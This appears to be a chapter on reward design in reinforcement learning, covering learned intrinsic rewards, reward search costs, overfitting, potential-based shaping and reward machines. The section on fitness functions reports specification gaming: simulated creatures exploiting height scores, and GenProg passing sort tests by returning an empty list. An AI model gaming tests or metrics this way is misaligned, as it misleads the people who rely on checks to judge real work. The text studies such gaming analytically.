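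The long backward calculation was fragile, because gradients tended to explode or vanish on the way. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, avoided this by looking at a single learning step. Their method, LIRPG, works with policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Let w be the weights of the agent's policy network, and θ those of a second network that produces an intrinsic reward. First, the agent learns from both rewards:

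w′ = w + α∇J_total(w)

J_total is the expected return when the agent receives the task reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward. (This λ is a weighting and has nothing to do with the λ in PGRD.) Then the program changes the intrinsic reward to raise J_task, the expected return from the task reward alone. The chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∇_θ J_task(w′) = ∇_w′ J_task(w′) × ∇_θ w′

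The first factor shows which changes to the new policy would improve performance on the task. The second shows how the new policy would have differed if the intrinsic reward had been slightly different. For an action a_t taken in state s_t, it is:

∇_θ w′ = αλ Σ γ^(i−t) ∇_θ r_θ(s_i, a_i) ∇_w log π_w(a_t | s_t)

The sum runs over the steps i from t to the end of the episode, r_θ is the intrinsic reward, and π_w is the probability that the old policy gives to the action. The product of the two factors raises the intrinsic reward for behaviour if learning from it would make the agent better at the task. Estimating the first factor properly would require a new episode with the new policy, but Zheng and colleagues reused the old episode and corrected for the difference in action probabilities between the two policies.

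Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games against A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The agents with learned rewards scored higher on all 15, and on nine of them the improvement was more than 10% on a scale based on human scores. The learned rewards also beat a small constant bonus for staying alive, except on Space Invaders and Asterix. However, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of settings for LIRPG on each game and reported the best, while plain A2C used its default settings. This comparison favors LIRPG because the best of many noisy results will tend to beat a single one, even if the method has no effect.

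The tests on simulated robots are better evidence, because LIRPG was not tuned for each robot. To make the task harder, the reward was accumulated and delivered only every 20 steps. LIRPG did significantly better than PPO alone on four of the five robots and worse on Ant. In another test, the policy learned only from the intrinsic reward, without the task reward. It did about as well as with both rewards on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah, so the intrinsic reward network had learned much of what the task required.

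### Rewards learned across many lifetimes

LIRPG accounts only for how one update affects the return from an episode, so it cannot favour an action that lowers return now but raises it many episodes later. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) call this objective "myopic" and return to the original form of the optimal reward problem. Each agent starts its lifetime with a random policy and an unfamiliar task, and only the reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next.

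They changed two things to give the reward a longer view. The reward network has a memory and receives the agent's whole history, so it can reward a visit to a new place and stop rewarding it later. And the program judges the reward by the task return over an entire life. A life can include thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, so the program traces the gradient through only five and uses another network to estimate the return from the rest of the life. They tested the method on four grid worlds:

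| World | Episodes in a life | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | Find an invisible goal that stays in one place for the whole life |
| Random ABC | 50 | Choose between objects worth −1 to 1 (A), −0.5 to 0 (B) and 0 to 0.5 (C), with values fixed for the life |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | The same choice, but the objects are boxes and the agent must fetch a key first |
| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap values every 250 episodes |

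In Random ABC, the learned reward led agents to visit A and C in the first two episodes, one in each, and then return to whichever was worth more. It discouraged B throughout. In Empty Rooms, it encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal and then to stop exploring, whereas a standard curiosity bonus based on visit counts kept them exploring. In Key-Box, agents with the task reward never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy. In the last world, the learned reward for the agent's current habit turned negative a few episodes before the values swapped, which weakened the habit and helped the agent change more quickly.

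When Zheng and colleagues removed the history from the reward network's input, performance fell sharply. Judging the reward by single episodes also hurt performance in every world except Empty Rooms. Trying A can lower the first episode's return by up to 1, and the benefit of the information gained appears only in later episodes.

The agents with ordinary rewards were a weak baseline because they brought no knowledge from earlier lives. RL² was a fairer comparison, and it outperformed the learned reward. It uses the same kind of training across lives, but to produce a policy that adapts by itself. An agent with a learned reward still has to learn how to move around, which an RL² agent can already do.

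The learned reward worked better than the RL² policy when the agent changed. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the agent's controls, swapping left with right and up with down, the RL² policy did badly, but new agents could still learn from the reward. The reward also worked for agents that could move diagonally and for Q-learning agents, although it had been trained only with policy-gradient agents. It scored the places agents reached rather than the actions they used to get there. This is some evidence against Sorg's finding that the best reward depends on the agent, though a reward can be useful to a new agent without being the best one for it.

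Training took many steps for such small worlds. According to the settings listed in the paper, learning the reward for Random ABC took about 256 million steps, while a lifetime in that world lasts at most 500 steps.

### What gradient methods require

Gradient ascent requires differentiating through the agent. AutoRL and genetic programming can score any agent, even one whose code is unavailable, but PGRD needs a planner with soft-max choices, and LIRPG needs a policy-gradient update. Gradient ascent also adjusts only numerical parameters, such as weights, so it cannot add a missing feature to a formula. A neural network reduces this problem because it can build features from raw inputs, but it still cannot use information missing from those inputs.

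Gradient ascent also needs some success to start from. In Dabney and Barto's experiments, if an agent in Hungry Thirsty never ate during its life, there was no gradient, and their program had to change the reward at random and try again. They also found many local optima, with more in more complex worlds. A population of varied candidates is less likely to get stuck at a local optimum.

The number of policy updates the gradient should account for is still a compromise. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) has one version that considers only the latest policy update and another that carries the gradient forward from update to update. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) still uses the one-step chain rule, but simplifies it by evaluating the first factor at the old policy, on the assumption that one update changes little. The reward also changes while the agent learns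 from it. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of these changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

People can read the weights that PGRD gives to a handful of named features, but LIRPG's reward network for Atari has about 1.7 million weights. Zheng and colleagues studied the network by letting trained agents play for 100,000 steps and plotting the average intrinsic reward for each action. The rewards for most actions varied widely during play, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions, but the plots do not show what it was rewarding. In the grid worlds, the researchers could add up the rewards along each path to see what the network encouraged, but an Atari game has too many situations for that. To find out whether such a reward has a loophole,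 a designer mostly has to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does.

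## Scoring candidate rewards: cost, overfitting and flawed measures of success

Measuring a trained agent's fitness is quick, but training the agent can take millions of steps, and most searches repeat the training for hundreds or thousands of candidate rewards. Each candidate's score is also noisy, applies to one kind of learner, and is only as good as the fitness function used to compute it.

### The cost of a full search

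Multiplying the number of candidates by the training each one needs gives these totals:

| Search | Candidates | Training steps per candidate | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry Thirsty, 2009, one life each | 3,240 | 75,000 | 243 million |
| Boxes, step condition, one life each | 54,000 | 20,000 | 1.08 billion |
| AutoRL on simulated bodies, with SAC | 1,000 | 2 million | 2 billion |
| AutoRL for navigation, reward phase | 1,000 | 5 million | 5 billion |
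| Hungry Thirsty, 2023, ten agents each | 5,196 | 4 million | 20.8 billion |
| AutoRL on Humanoid, with PPO | 1,000 | 158 million | 158 billion |

The first two totals are minimums, because Singh and colleagues tested each reward over many lives and several combinations of learning settings. With 100 lives and nine combinations, for example, the 243 million steps would become 219 billion.

A step in a grid world takes very little computing, so a search there can run billions of them. Neural networks make each step much slower. Booth and colleagues scored all 5,196 of their Hungry Thirsty rewards with Q-learning, which only updates a table. With deep learning algorithms, each agent took 3 to 11 minutes to train. Training ten agents on every reward would have taken 108 to 397 days of computing per algorithm, so they tested only 107 rewards with these algorithms.

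### Lucky winners

Two agents trained on the same reward can get very different scores, because chance affects their starting networks and their experience. A search that picks the reward with the highest score therefore tends to pick one that scored well partly by luck.

Suppose 1,000 candidate rewards for the parcel robot are all equally good. Agents trained on them complete 70% of their trips on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs. If the program trains one agent per candidate, the top agent will complete about 86% of its trips, even though its reward is no better than the rest. With three agents per candidate, the highest average falls to about 79%, but the search requires three times as much training.

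A result from Booth and colleagues may show this effect. They picked out one reward because its average score was 232,055 with DDQN, a variant of DQN, but only 107 with A2C. When they repeated the test with 30 more agents per algorithm, the ranges they reported were centred on about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still statistically significant, but much smaller.

Luck matters less if the designer needs only one good agent. AutoRL returns the best trained agent as well as its reward, and an agent that learned well by luck keeps its skill. The reward is less reliable, since the next agent trained on it may do worse.

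The usual precaution is to train new agents on the winning reward. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, scored each candidate with three training runs, then trained ten new agents on the winner and reported those agents' results. Retraining gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen reward's performance, but it cannot recover a better reward that the search rejected after an unlucky run.

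### Cheaper scores

Training many agents at once saves time but not computation. An agent in AutoRL's navigation search took about 12 hours to train, so training 1,000 in sequence would have taken 500 days. With 100 running in parallel, Chiang and colleagues finished in 12 days. But the search uses completed results to choose its next candidates, so if all 1,000 agents trained at once, every candidate would be a random guess.

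A search can also save computation by giving most candidates only a short training run. Dierkes and colleagues used DEHB, an evolutionary method with three lengths of training, each three times as long as the one before. With nine candidates, for example, the program trains all nine for a ninth of the full length, the best three for a third, and the best one in full. Each round takes as much training as one full run, so the total is three full runs instead of nine. A search with DEHB took the equivalent of 133 full training runs with PPO and 80 with SAC, compared with 1,000 for AutoRL.

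Alet and colleagues estimated that testing tens of thousands of curiosity programs in their hardest environments would take "decades of GPU computation". An agent could solve some of their environments in a few hundred steps but needed tens of millions for others, so the researchers searched in a grid world first and stopped weak agents early.

All these shortcuts rely on early or easy results predicting later, harder ones. In Faust and colleagues' experiments, some agents trained with AutoRL's rewards learned more slowly than the baselines and reached their best performance only late in training. A search that stopped slow starters might have discarded those rewards. Alet and colleagues accepted a similar risk because they wanted general programs and reasoned that a program that works only in hard environments is less general.

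### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can also score well because it suits the agent used in the search. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats another reward with one learning algorithm and its settings, but loses to that reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

To measure how common this is, they ranked their 5,196 rewards by the number of steps without hunger that agents achieved over the whole of training. They then changed the discount factor γ or the learning rate α of the Q-learning agents and ranked the rewards again. With the smaller set of 107 rewards, they compared four algorithms. They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Leaving ties aside, it also gives the share of pairs of rewards that both rankings put in the same order, which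 is (1 + τ)/2:

| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |

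For most of these changes, the better of two rewards before the change is barely more likely than the other to be better afterwards.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Each score averages only ten agents, and many of the rewards may be about equally good or equally useless, so chance may decide their order. Even two rankings made with identical settings would not agree perfectly. The 107 rewards are especially alike because people wrote all of them and Booth and colleagues kept only those that encoded the task correctly in easy layouts.

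But some individual differences are too large to be noise. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 training runs of 400,000 steps each, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 with γ = 0.99. This is probably because an endless series of −1 rewards adds up to −5 with γ = 0.8 and −100 with γ = 0.99. If the agent's value estimates start near zero, they have to fall much further with γ = 0.99, and until they do, every untried action looks better than the ones the agent knows.

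The best reward also changed. With γ = 0.99, it was −0.05 for being hungry and 0.5 for not being hungry, with no penalty for thirst. Singh and colleagues had used the same discount factor and kind of agent, but their best reward penalised thirst. Their agents lived one long life, while the agents here had 2,000 short episodes, so the way training is divided up may affect which reward is best.

Booth and colleagues then looked for overfitting in the rewards that their 30 participants had written by trial and error. They retrained agents on every reward the participants had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with fixed settings. They counted a final choice as overfit if, with any of the three algorithms, a reward the same person had rejected beat it by more than 20,000 steps without hunger out of a million. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in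 easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

The 68% is a generous count because the threshold is only 2% of the steps and a rejected reward had three chances to pass it. Participants were also asked to choose a reward for their own algorithm and settings, not for these three.

Rewards can also overfit to an environment. More than half of the participants' final rewards failed when food and water were in opposite corners, but 25 of the 30 encoded the task correctly when the corners were neighbouring. One participant gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and drinks gets 0.5 per step. If the food is three steps away, going there and eating for ten steps earns about 0.7 per step. If it is nine steps away,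 the trip earns 0.5 per step at best, and usually less, because thirst tends to return on the way. The program picked new corners for each agent, and a third of the possible layouts put food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained only three agents, the minimum allowed, therefore had a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout.

### What carries over to automatic search

The rankings apply directly to automatic search because Booth and colleagues used no human judgement to make them. They scored every reward by training agents, as an exhaustive search does. We should therefore expect a search that uses one algorithm with one group of settings to find a reward that suits that combination. A search also tries far more candidates than a person does, so it has more chances to pick one that wins by luck.

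A search has no intuitions about which conditions look good, so it does not repeat the participants' main error of ranking them that way. If an agent stays at the water and never eats, its reward gets a low score. But a search would make the same mistake about layouts if it scored agents only in easy ones. Singh and colleagues avoided this by drawing random layouts for each reward, as did Niekum when evolving reward programs. AutoRL's navigation agents trained in a single small building and still worked in larger ones, but this does not show whether the same reward would be best for training new agents elsewhere.

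Booth and colleagues also criticise the habit of finding a reward first and then tuning everything else around it, as AutoRL did for navigation. Dierkes and colleagues tested the alternative, a search over reward weights and learning settings together. These are the median results with SAC when the search considered only average performance:

| Task and measure | Reward weights only | Learning settings only | Both |
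|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, landing time (lower is better) | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, distance | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,199 |
| Humanoid, distance | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, dirt removed by a robot arm | 108 | 132 | 136 |

The joint search had more numbers to choose, yet with the same budget it was never far behind the better of the two separate searches, and on Humanoid it was well ahead. Tuning the reward alone beat tuning the settings alone by only 8% on Humanoid, whereas Faust and colleagues reported 489%. The two studies used different simulators and default settings, so the 489% reflects AutoRL's baseline more than the effect of rewards in general.

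Dierkes and colleagues also tried choosing the reward weights at random while DEHB tuned the hyperparameters. This scored 5,913 on Humanoid, nearly as good as the full method, so a better way of choosing weights than random sampling added little on that task.

### The specification problem moves to the fitness function

A better search does not help if the fitness function rewards the wrong thing, because any omission in it misleads the outer loop.

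The best-known example from AutoRL is the Standup agent that kept falling over and getting up again. On the standard reward, which the search used as its fitness function, this agent outscored agents that rose to a steady crouch. The main text of Faust and colleagues' paper describes a loop of jumping and falling and attributes it to Humanoid, the walking task, but the appendix places the loop in Standup. The appendix is more likely to be right, because the main text compares the loop with an agent selected for height.

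It isn't clear that the loop exploited a flaw. The standard reward's main term is for height, so an agent that stood up and stayed up might have scored higher, but the search may never have produced one. None of the reward's terms measures whether the agent has stopped falling over, so the case does show that a score can rise even when a person would reject the behaviour at a glance.

Searches that evolved bodies or programs directly provide clearer cases of exploitation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of evolution surprising researchers. In one, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the successful creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that never moved.

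Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. This ruled out the towers, and some new creatures scored almost ten times higher than before. These were long poles with a heavy head that kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air without any jump.

In another case, a program called GenProg evolved repairs for faulty software, including a program that sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

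Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often this happens. They suggest it happens because experts leave what they take for granted out of the fitness function. For example, a search for a lens design beat the previous best designs with a lens more than 20 metres thick, because nobody had thought to limit the thickness.

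A search over rewards has less freedom than these searches had. It can exploit a loophole only if one of its candidate rewards trains an agent to do so, and a template with four weights can produce only a limited range of behaviors. A larger search space makes both good rewards and loopholes easier to reach.

### Is a fitness function easier to write?

Defenders of reward search reply that a fitness function is usually easier to get right than a reward function. A reward has to guide the agent at every step, while a fitness function can score a whole episode after it ends. Dierkes and colleagues call such measures "commonly straightforward to define", and their own examples are landing time, distance travelled and dirt removed.

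Faust and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They compared agents that AutoRL had selected for distance or height alone with agents it had selected for the full standard reward, scoring both groups on both measures. On Humanoid, the agents selected for distance alone travelled farthest, and on the other bodies the two groups were about equal. Selecting for the standard reward produced the highest standard scores in 13 of 16 comparisons, as expected, but Faust and colleagues considered the overall results similar, so selecting for distance or height alone lost little in these tasks.

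However, the searches that used simple measures still relied on a reward template with expert-chosen terms for effort, impact and survival. The result therefore shows that a search can use a simple measure to balance good terms, but not that a simple measure is enough when the search must also find the terms.

The reply is weakest when the goal is hard to measure. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that Hungry Thirsty has an obvious measure of success and that specifying one is often difficult. A self-driving car, for example, should be safe, quick and considerate. Measuring its success requires someone to decide how much delay is worth a small reduction in risk, which is the same weighting problem that made the reward hard to write.

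The reply also fails when a measure is easy to state but leaves out part of what the designer wants. A second measure can help with some omissions. Dierkes and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of an agent's scores from its average to favor consistent agents in the search. With SAC on Humanoid, the variation fell from 12% of the average to 1%, with no loss in average distance. But a designer can add such a term only for a problem that somebody has already noticed. Krcah found the somersaulting poles by watching them after the scores had improved almost tenfold, and videos revealed the loop in Standup.

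## Deriving rewards from plans, abstractions and logical specifications

An outer loop can evaluate a reward only by training an agent on it. If the designer can describe the task in another form, such as a rough map, a plan or a rule about the order of events, a program can sometimes calculate a reward from that description and skip the loop. The designer then relies on a proof instead of test results. Much of this work builds on a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that some shaping rewards can guide an agent without changing which policy is best.

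### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D, an agent starts at A and gets a reward of 1 for reaching D, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to D earns the reward on the third step, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards D. Walking straight there now returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 in bonuses and 0.81 for arriving, a total of 3.52. But an agent that walks back and forth between A and B forever collects a bonus on every second step, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so the best policy is now never to reach D. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting its shaping reward repeatedly.

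Ng and colleagues' remedy takes the bonus back when the agent returns. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for moving to states with higher potential and penalizes it for moving back to states with lower potential. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) restates an earlier theorem that any policy optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it.

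To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels a term from the third, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the agent goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to 0. If the episode ends, the designer removes that term by giving end states a potential of 0. Shaping therefore adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy, which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

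In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to D, which gives −3, −2, −1 and 0:

| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 |
| B to C | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 |
| C to D | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |
| B back to A | 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7 |

An agent that walks straight to D collects a discounted shaping reward of 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 3. One that turns back once at B collects 1.2 − 0.63 + 0.972 + 0.802 + 0.656, which is also 3, and one that walks between A and B forever collects 3 as well. With the task reward added, the direct route returns 3.81 and the route with one detour returns 3.66. The difference of 0.15 is the same as before shaping.

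The condition on end states is easy to overlook. If an episode can end in states with different potentials, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards the agent for finishing in the one with the highest potential, regardless of the task reward there.

Grzes and Kudenko, in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), note that Ng and colleagues proved this form necessary as well as sufficient for preserving the best policy. Any other bonus on moves between states changes the best policy in at least one task.

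### Shaping as a set of starting values

The theorem does not cover how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora showed how a potential affects a Q-learning agent during learning by comparing two agents. The first receives the shaping reward and starts with ordinary estimates, say 0 for every action. The second receives no shaping reward, but its initial estimates for the actions in each state s are higher by Φ(s).

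When both agents step from A to B, the first gets a shaping reward of 1.2 and its estimates start at 0, so its error is 1.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1.2. The second gets no reward, but its estimates start at −3 in A and −2 in B, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2, and both agents make the same correction. Wiewiora proved by induction that the corrections stay equal, because if the two sets of estimates have changed by equal amounts so far, the next correction is equal too. The estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Agents that choose by comparing the actions in a state, as nearly all do, therefore behave identically.

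For such agents, a potential is an initial estimate of how good each state is, and experience gradually replaces it. This is why Niekum wrote that shaping rewards can lose their effect as an agent learns, and searched instead for rewards that define a new problem.

A first guess can also slow the agent's learning. Suppose the agent at A walks into the end wall first. It stays at A and gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3. Its estimate for bumping into the wall is now higher than its estimate for the untried step towards D, so it keeps bumping until a random move takes it away from the wall. The theorem still holds, since the shaping rewards for bumping forever add up to 3, as they do on every other path. But Wiewiora warned that starting values that are too low can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while in a world without chance, high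 ones keep the growth polynomial.

Even with a perfect potential, how much shaping helps depends on the agent's initial value estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the true optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The best action in each state then earns 0 in total, and every worse action earns less. If all estimates start at 0, the best action looks no better than the untried ones, so the agent has to try those too. If they start slightly below 0, the best action looks better than the untried ones as soon as the agent takes it. The paper then gets the same benefit by adjusting the potential instead of the estimates.

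There is little reason to use a shaping reward when an agent keeps its estimates in a table, because filling the table with an initial guess has the same effect. But *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence "unrealistically strict", and they do fail for many modern agents. A neural network has no table entries to fill in, so a shaping reward is often the simpler way to give it the same guess.

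### Where the potential comes from

The optimal value of each state would make an excellent potential, but computing those values exactly amounts to solving the task. Automatic methods therefore approximate them with less computation.

One source of potentials is a simplified version of the problem. *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions* (Marthi, 2007) starts from an abstraction that groups similar states and treats long sequences of actions as single steps. The program learns what those steps do, solves the resulting small problem, and uses the value of each group as the potential of every state in it. Marthi reported significantly faster learning.

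Rewards can also be derived from a symbolic plan. Grzes and Kudenko compared this approach with using the solution to a simplified problem, in a maze of 13 by 18 squares with six flags. An episode ends when the agent reaches the exit, and the reward is proportional to the number of flags it brings. The possible combinations of position and flags give up to about 15,000 situations. The simplified problem records only which of seven rooms and halls the agent is in and which flags it has. This gives 7 × 2⁶ = 448 situations, and the program can solve the simplified problem before learning begins.

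The plan came from a description of the maze in STRIPS, a planning language that lists what each action requires and changes. Taking a flag, for example, requires the robot and the flag to be in the same room. A standard planner then found a sequence of 16 moves and pick-ups that collects all six flags. The potential of a state is the number of plan steps the agent has completed. If the agent leaves the plan, it keeps the potential of the last plan state it visited, so it loses little reward by leaving and can look for something better.

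Without shaping, a SARSA agent took the flag nearest the exit and left, and it never learned to bring more than one flag in any of ten runs. With the plan as its potential, it learned to collect all six, though not in every run. Using the solution to the simplified problem as the potential worked less well than cruder forms of shaping, even though that solution rates every situation and the plan covers only those along one route. Grzes and Kudenko think the extra information made the results worse because the potential rose along many routes, so the agent tried them all and settled on a short, poor one before it had practised any long one enough. In the first 50 episodes of one run, the agent visited 202 of the simplified problem's situations with this potential, compared with 106 with the plan.

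The choice of agent mattered as much as the choice of potential. DynaQ, which learns a model of the world and practises in it, delivered an average of 5.4 of the six flags without shaping, and all six in every run with plan-based shaping.

Grzes and Kudenko also gave the planner wrong information about the maze:

- When the planner did not know about a door, the agent found the shortcut for itself, because passing through the door raised its potential by three steps at once.
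- When the plan used a door that did not exist, SARSA failed badly, while DynaQ came close to the best route.
- When nobody told the planner about one of the flags, only DynaQ with plan-based shaping did better than the faulty plan.

Shaping rewards with a wrong plan still leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agents did not always learn that policy. *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping*, by Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, reports that agents had sometimes done better with no prior knowledge than with knowledge that was only partly wrong, and proposes revising the knowledge during learning. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* instead weakens the guarantee so that shaping preserves only the agent's long-term behaviour, which leaves more freedom to reward the agent for following an approximate plan. The paper applies this method to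 simulated robot arms.

*Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) proposed that a potential can also be learned from earlier tasks. A robot that looks for heat sources in different buildings needs a new map for each one, but its thermometer works the same way in all of them. After each task, the program fits a function that predicts a state's value from such shared sensor readings. That function supplies the potential in the next task.

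They tested this on a puzzle in which the agent must steer a rod around obstacles until its tip touches a target. Five beacons gave off signals, and one of them was always at the target. Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, report results for a large test puzzle that takes 69 steps to solve. An untrained agent needed more than 100,000 steps to reach the target for the first time. Training on one small puzzle cut this to about 70,000 at most, and training on six cut it to between 20,000 and 40,000. However, trained agents did not settle on a good route in fewer episodes, because they first had to unlearn overly optimistic estimates. If the beacon stood at the target in training but at a random place in the test, the first success could take nearly four times as long as with no training. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning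 of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, learned the potential during the task itself, without using earlier tasks.

### Rewards for what has happened so far

A logical specification can produce the reward itself, rather than supplement an existing one as a potential does. That reward can depend on the past. For example, an office robot should be rewarded for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it, even though its present situation is the same whether or not anybody did.

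Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), wrote such rewards in temporal logic, which adds words about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Their version has four, all of them about the past:

- "Previously x" means that x was true one step ago.
- "Once x" means that x was true at some point up to now.
- "Always x" means that x has been true at every step so far.
- "x since y" means that y happened at some point and x has been true ever since.

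The designer attaches a number to each formula, and the robot receives that number on every step at which the formula is true. The formula "Delivery and once request" rewards every delivery after the first request, so the robot could keep collecting reward by delivering coffee all day after a single request. To reward only the first delivery after each request, the designer can instead write "Delivery and previously (no delivery since request)". To reward speed, the designer can attach separate numbers to delivery within one, two and three steps of the request. A delivery within one step satisfies all three formulas, so the robot receives the sum.

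Standard learning and planning algorithms can't use a reward that depends on the whole history, so Bacchus and colleagues' program works out which parts of the history matter. It takes a formula and determines what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to hold now. For example, "once request" is true now if there is a request now or if "once request" was true one step ago, so the robot only needs to remember whether anyone has asked yet. The program adds such facts to the states, so that the reward depends only on the current state and standard algorithms can use it.

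Later work on reinforcement learning mostly used linear temporal logic, whose operators look forwards. In that logic, "fetch coffee, then deliver it, never touching the plants" becomes:

eventually (coffee and eventually office) and always (not plant)

### The coffee task as a reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, made the memory explicit. A reward machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that picks the next state from the events of the current step, and a rule that sets the reward. Their running example is a grid of offices with coffee, mail and fragile decorations, which are plants in this version of the task. The coffee machine looks like this:

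| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | touches a plant | failed | 0 |
| No coffee yet | reaches the coffee, no plant | has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | anything else | no coffee yet | 0 |
| Has coffee | touches a plant | failed | 0 |
| Has coffee | reaches the office, no plant | delivered | 1 |
| Has coffee | anything else | has coffee | 0 |

"Failed" and "delivered" are end states. If the agent enters the office without coffee, the machine stays in its first state and gives no reward, but if the agent fetches coffee first, entering the office gives a reward of 1. The agent chooses its actions based on both its position and the machine's state, and given both, the reward no longer depends on the past.

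A designer can check this table line by line, which nobody could do with a reward network of 1.7 million weights. In the 2018 version, a robot with coffee gets its reward of 1 for reaching the office "regardless" of other events, so it would be rewarded even if it broke a decoration on the same step. This small gap did no harm, because no square in the example contains both an office and a decoration. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) closed it by adding "and no decoration" to the condition.

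Programs can translate temporal logic and other languages into such a machine, so designers don't have to draw it themselves. The machine can have loops, as in a patrol that starts again after the last stop. But its memory is finite, so it can't keep a count that has no upper limit.

### Using the machine to learn faster

Most reward functions are closed boxes to the agent, which finds out what they pay only by trying things. Toro Icarte and colleagues' 2018 algorithm, QRM, lets the agent use the machine's rules. It keeps separate Q estimates for each machine state u and, after every step, updates all of them:

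Q_u(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_u(s, a) + α[r_u + γ max Q_u′(s′, b)]

Here r_u is the reward the machine would have given in state u, and u′ is the state it would have moved to. Suppose the agent happens to enter the office without coffee. It earns nothing, but under the machine's rules the same step would have earned 1 with coffee. The agent therefore learns the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee. It can also learn about several tasks from one experience. In the example, it learned to deliver coffee, to patrol four points in order, and to deliver both coffee and mail, using 13 sets of estimates, one for each state of three machines with four, four and five states.

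QRM converges to the best policy if the agent keeps its estimates in tables and tries every action in every state often enough. Hierarchical methods, which break a task into separate subtasks, lack this guarantee. An agent that learns "get coffee" as a separate subtask will go to the nearest coffee, even if going to another one would make the whole trip to the office shorter. In two grid-like worlds, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that QRM reached the best policy, while hierarchical methods could get stuck on worse ones. In a third world with continuous positions, QRM with neural networks found better policies than the hierarchical methods, and did so sooner.

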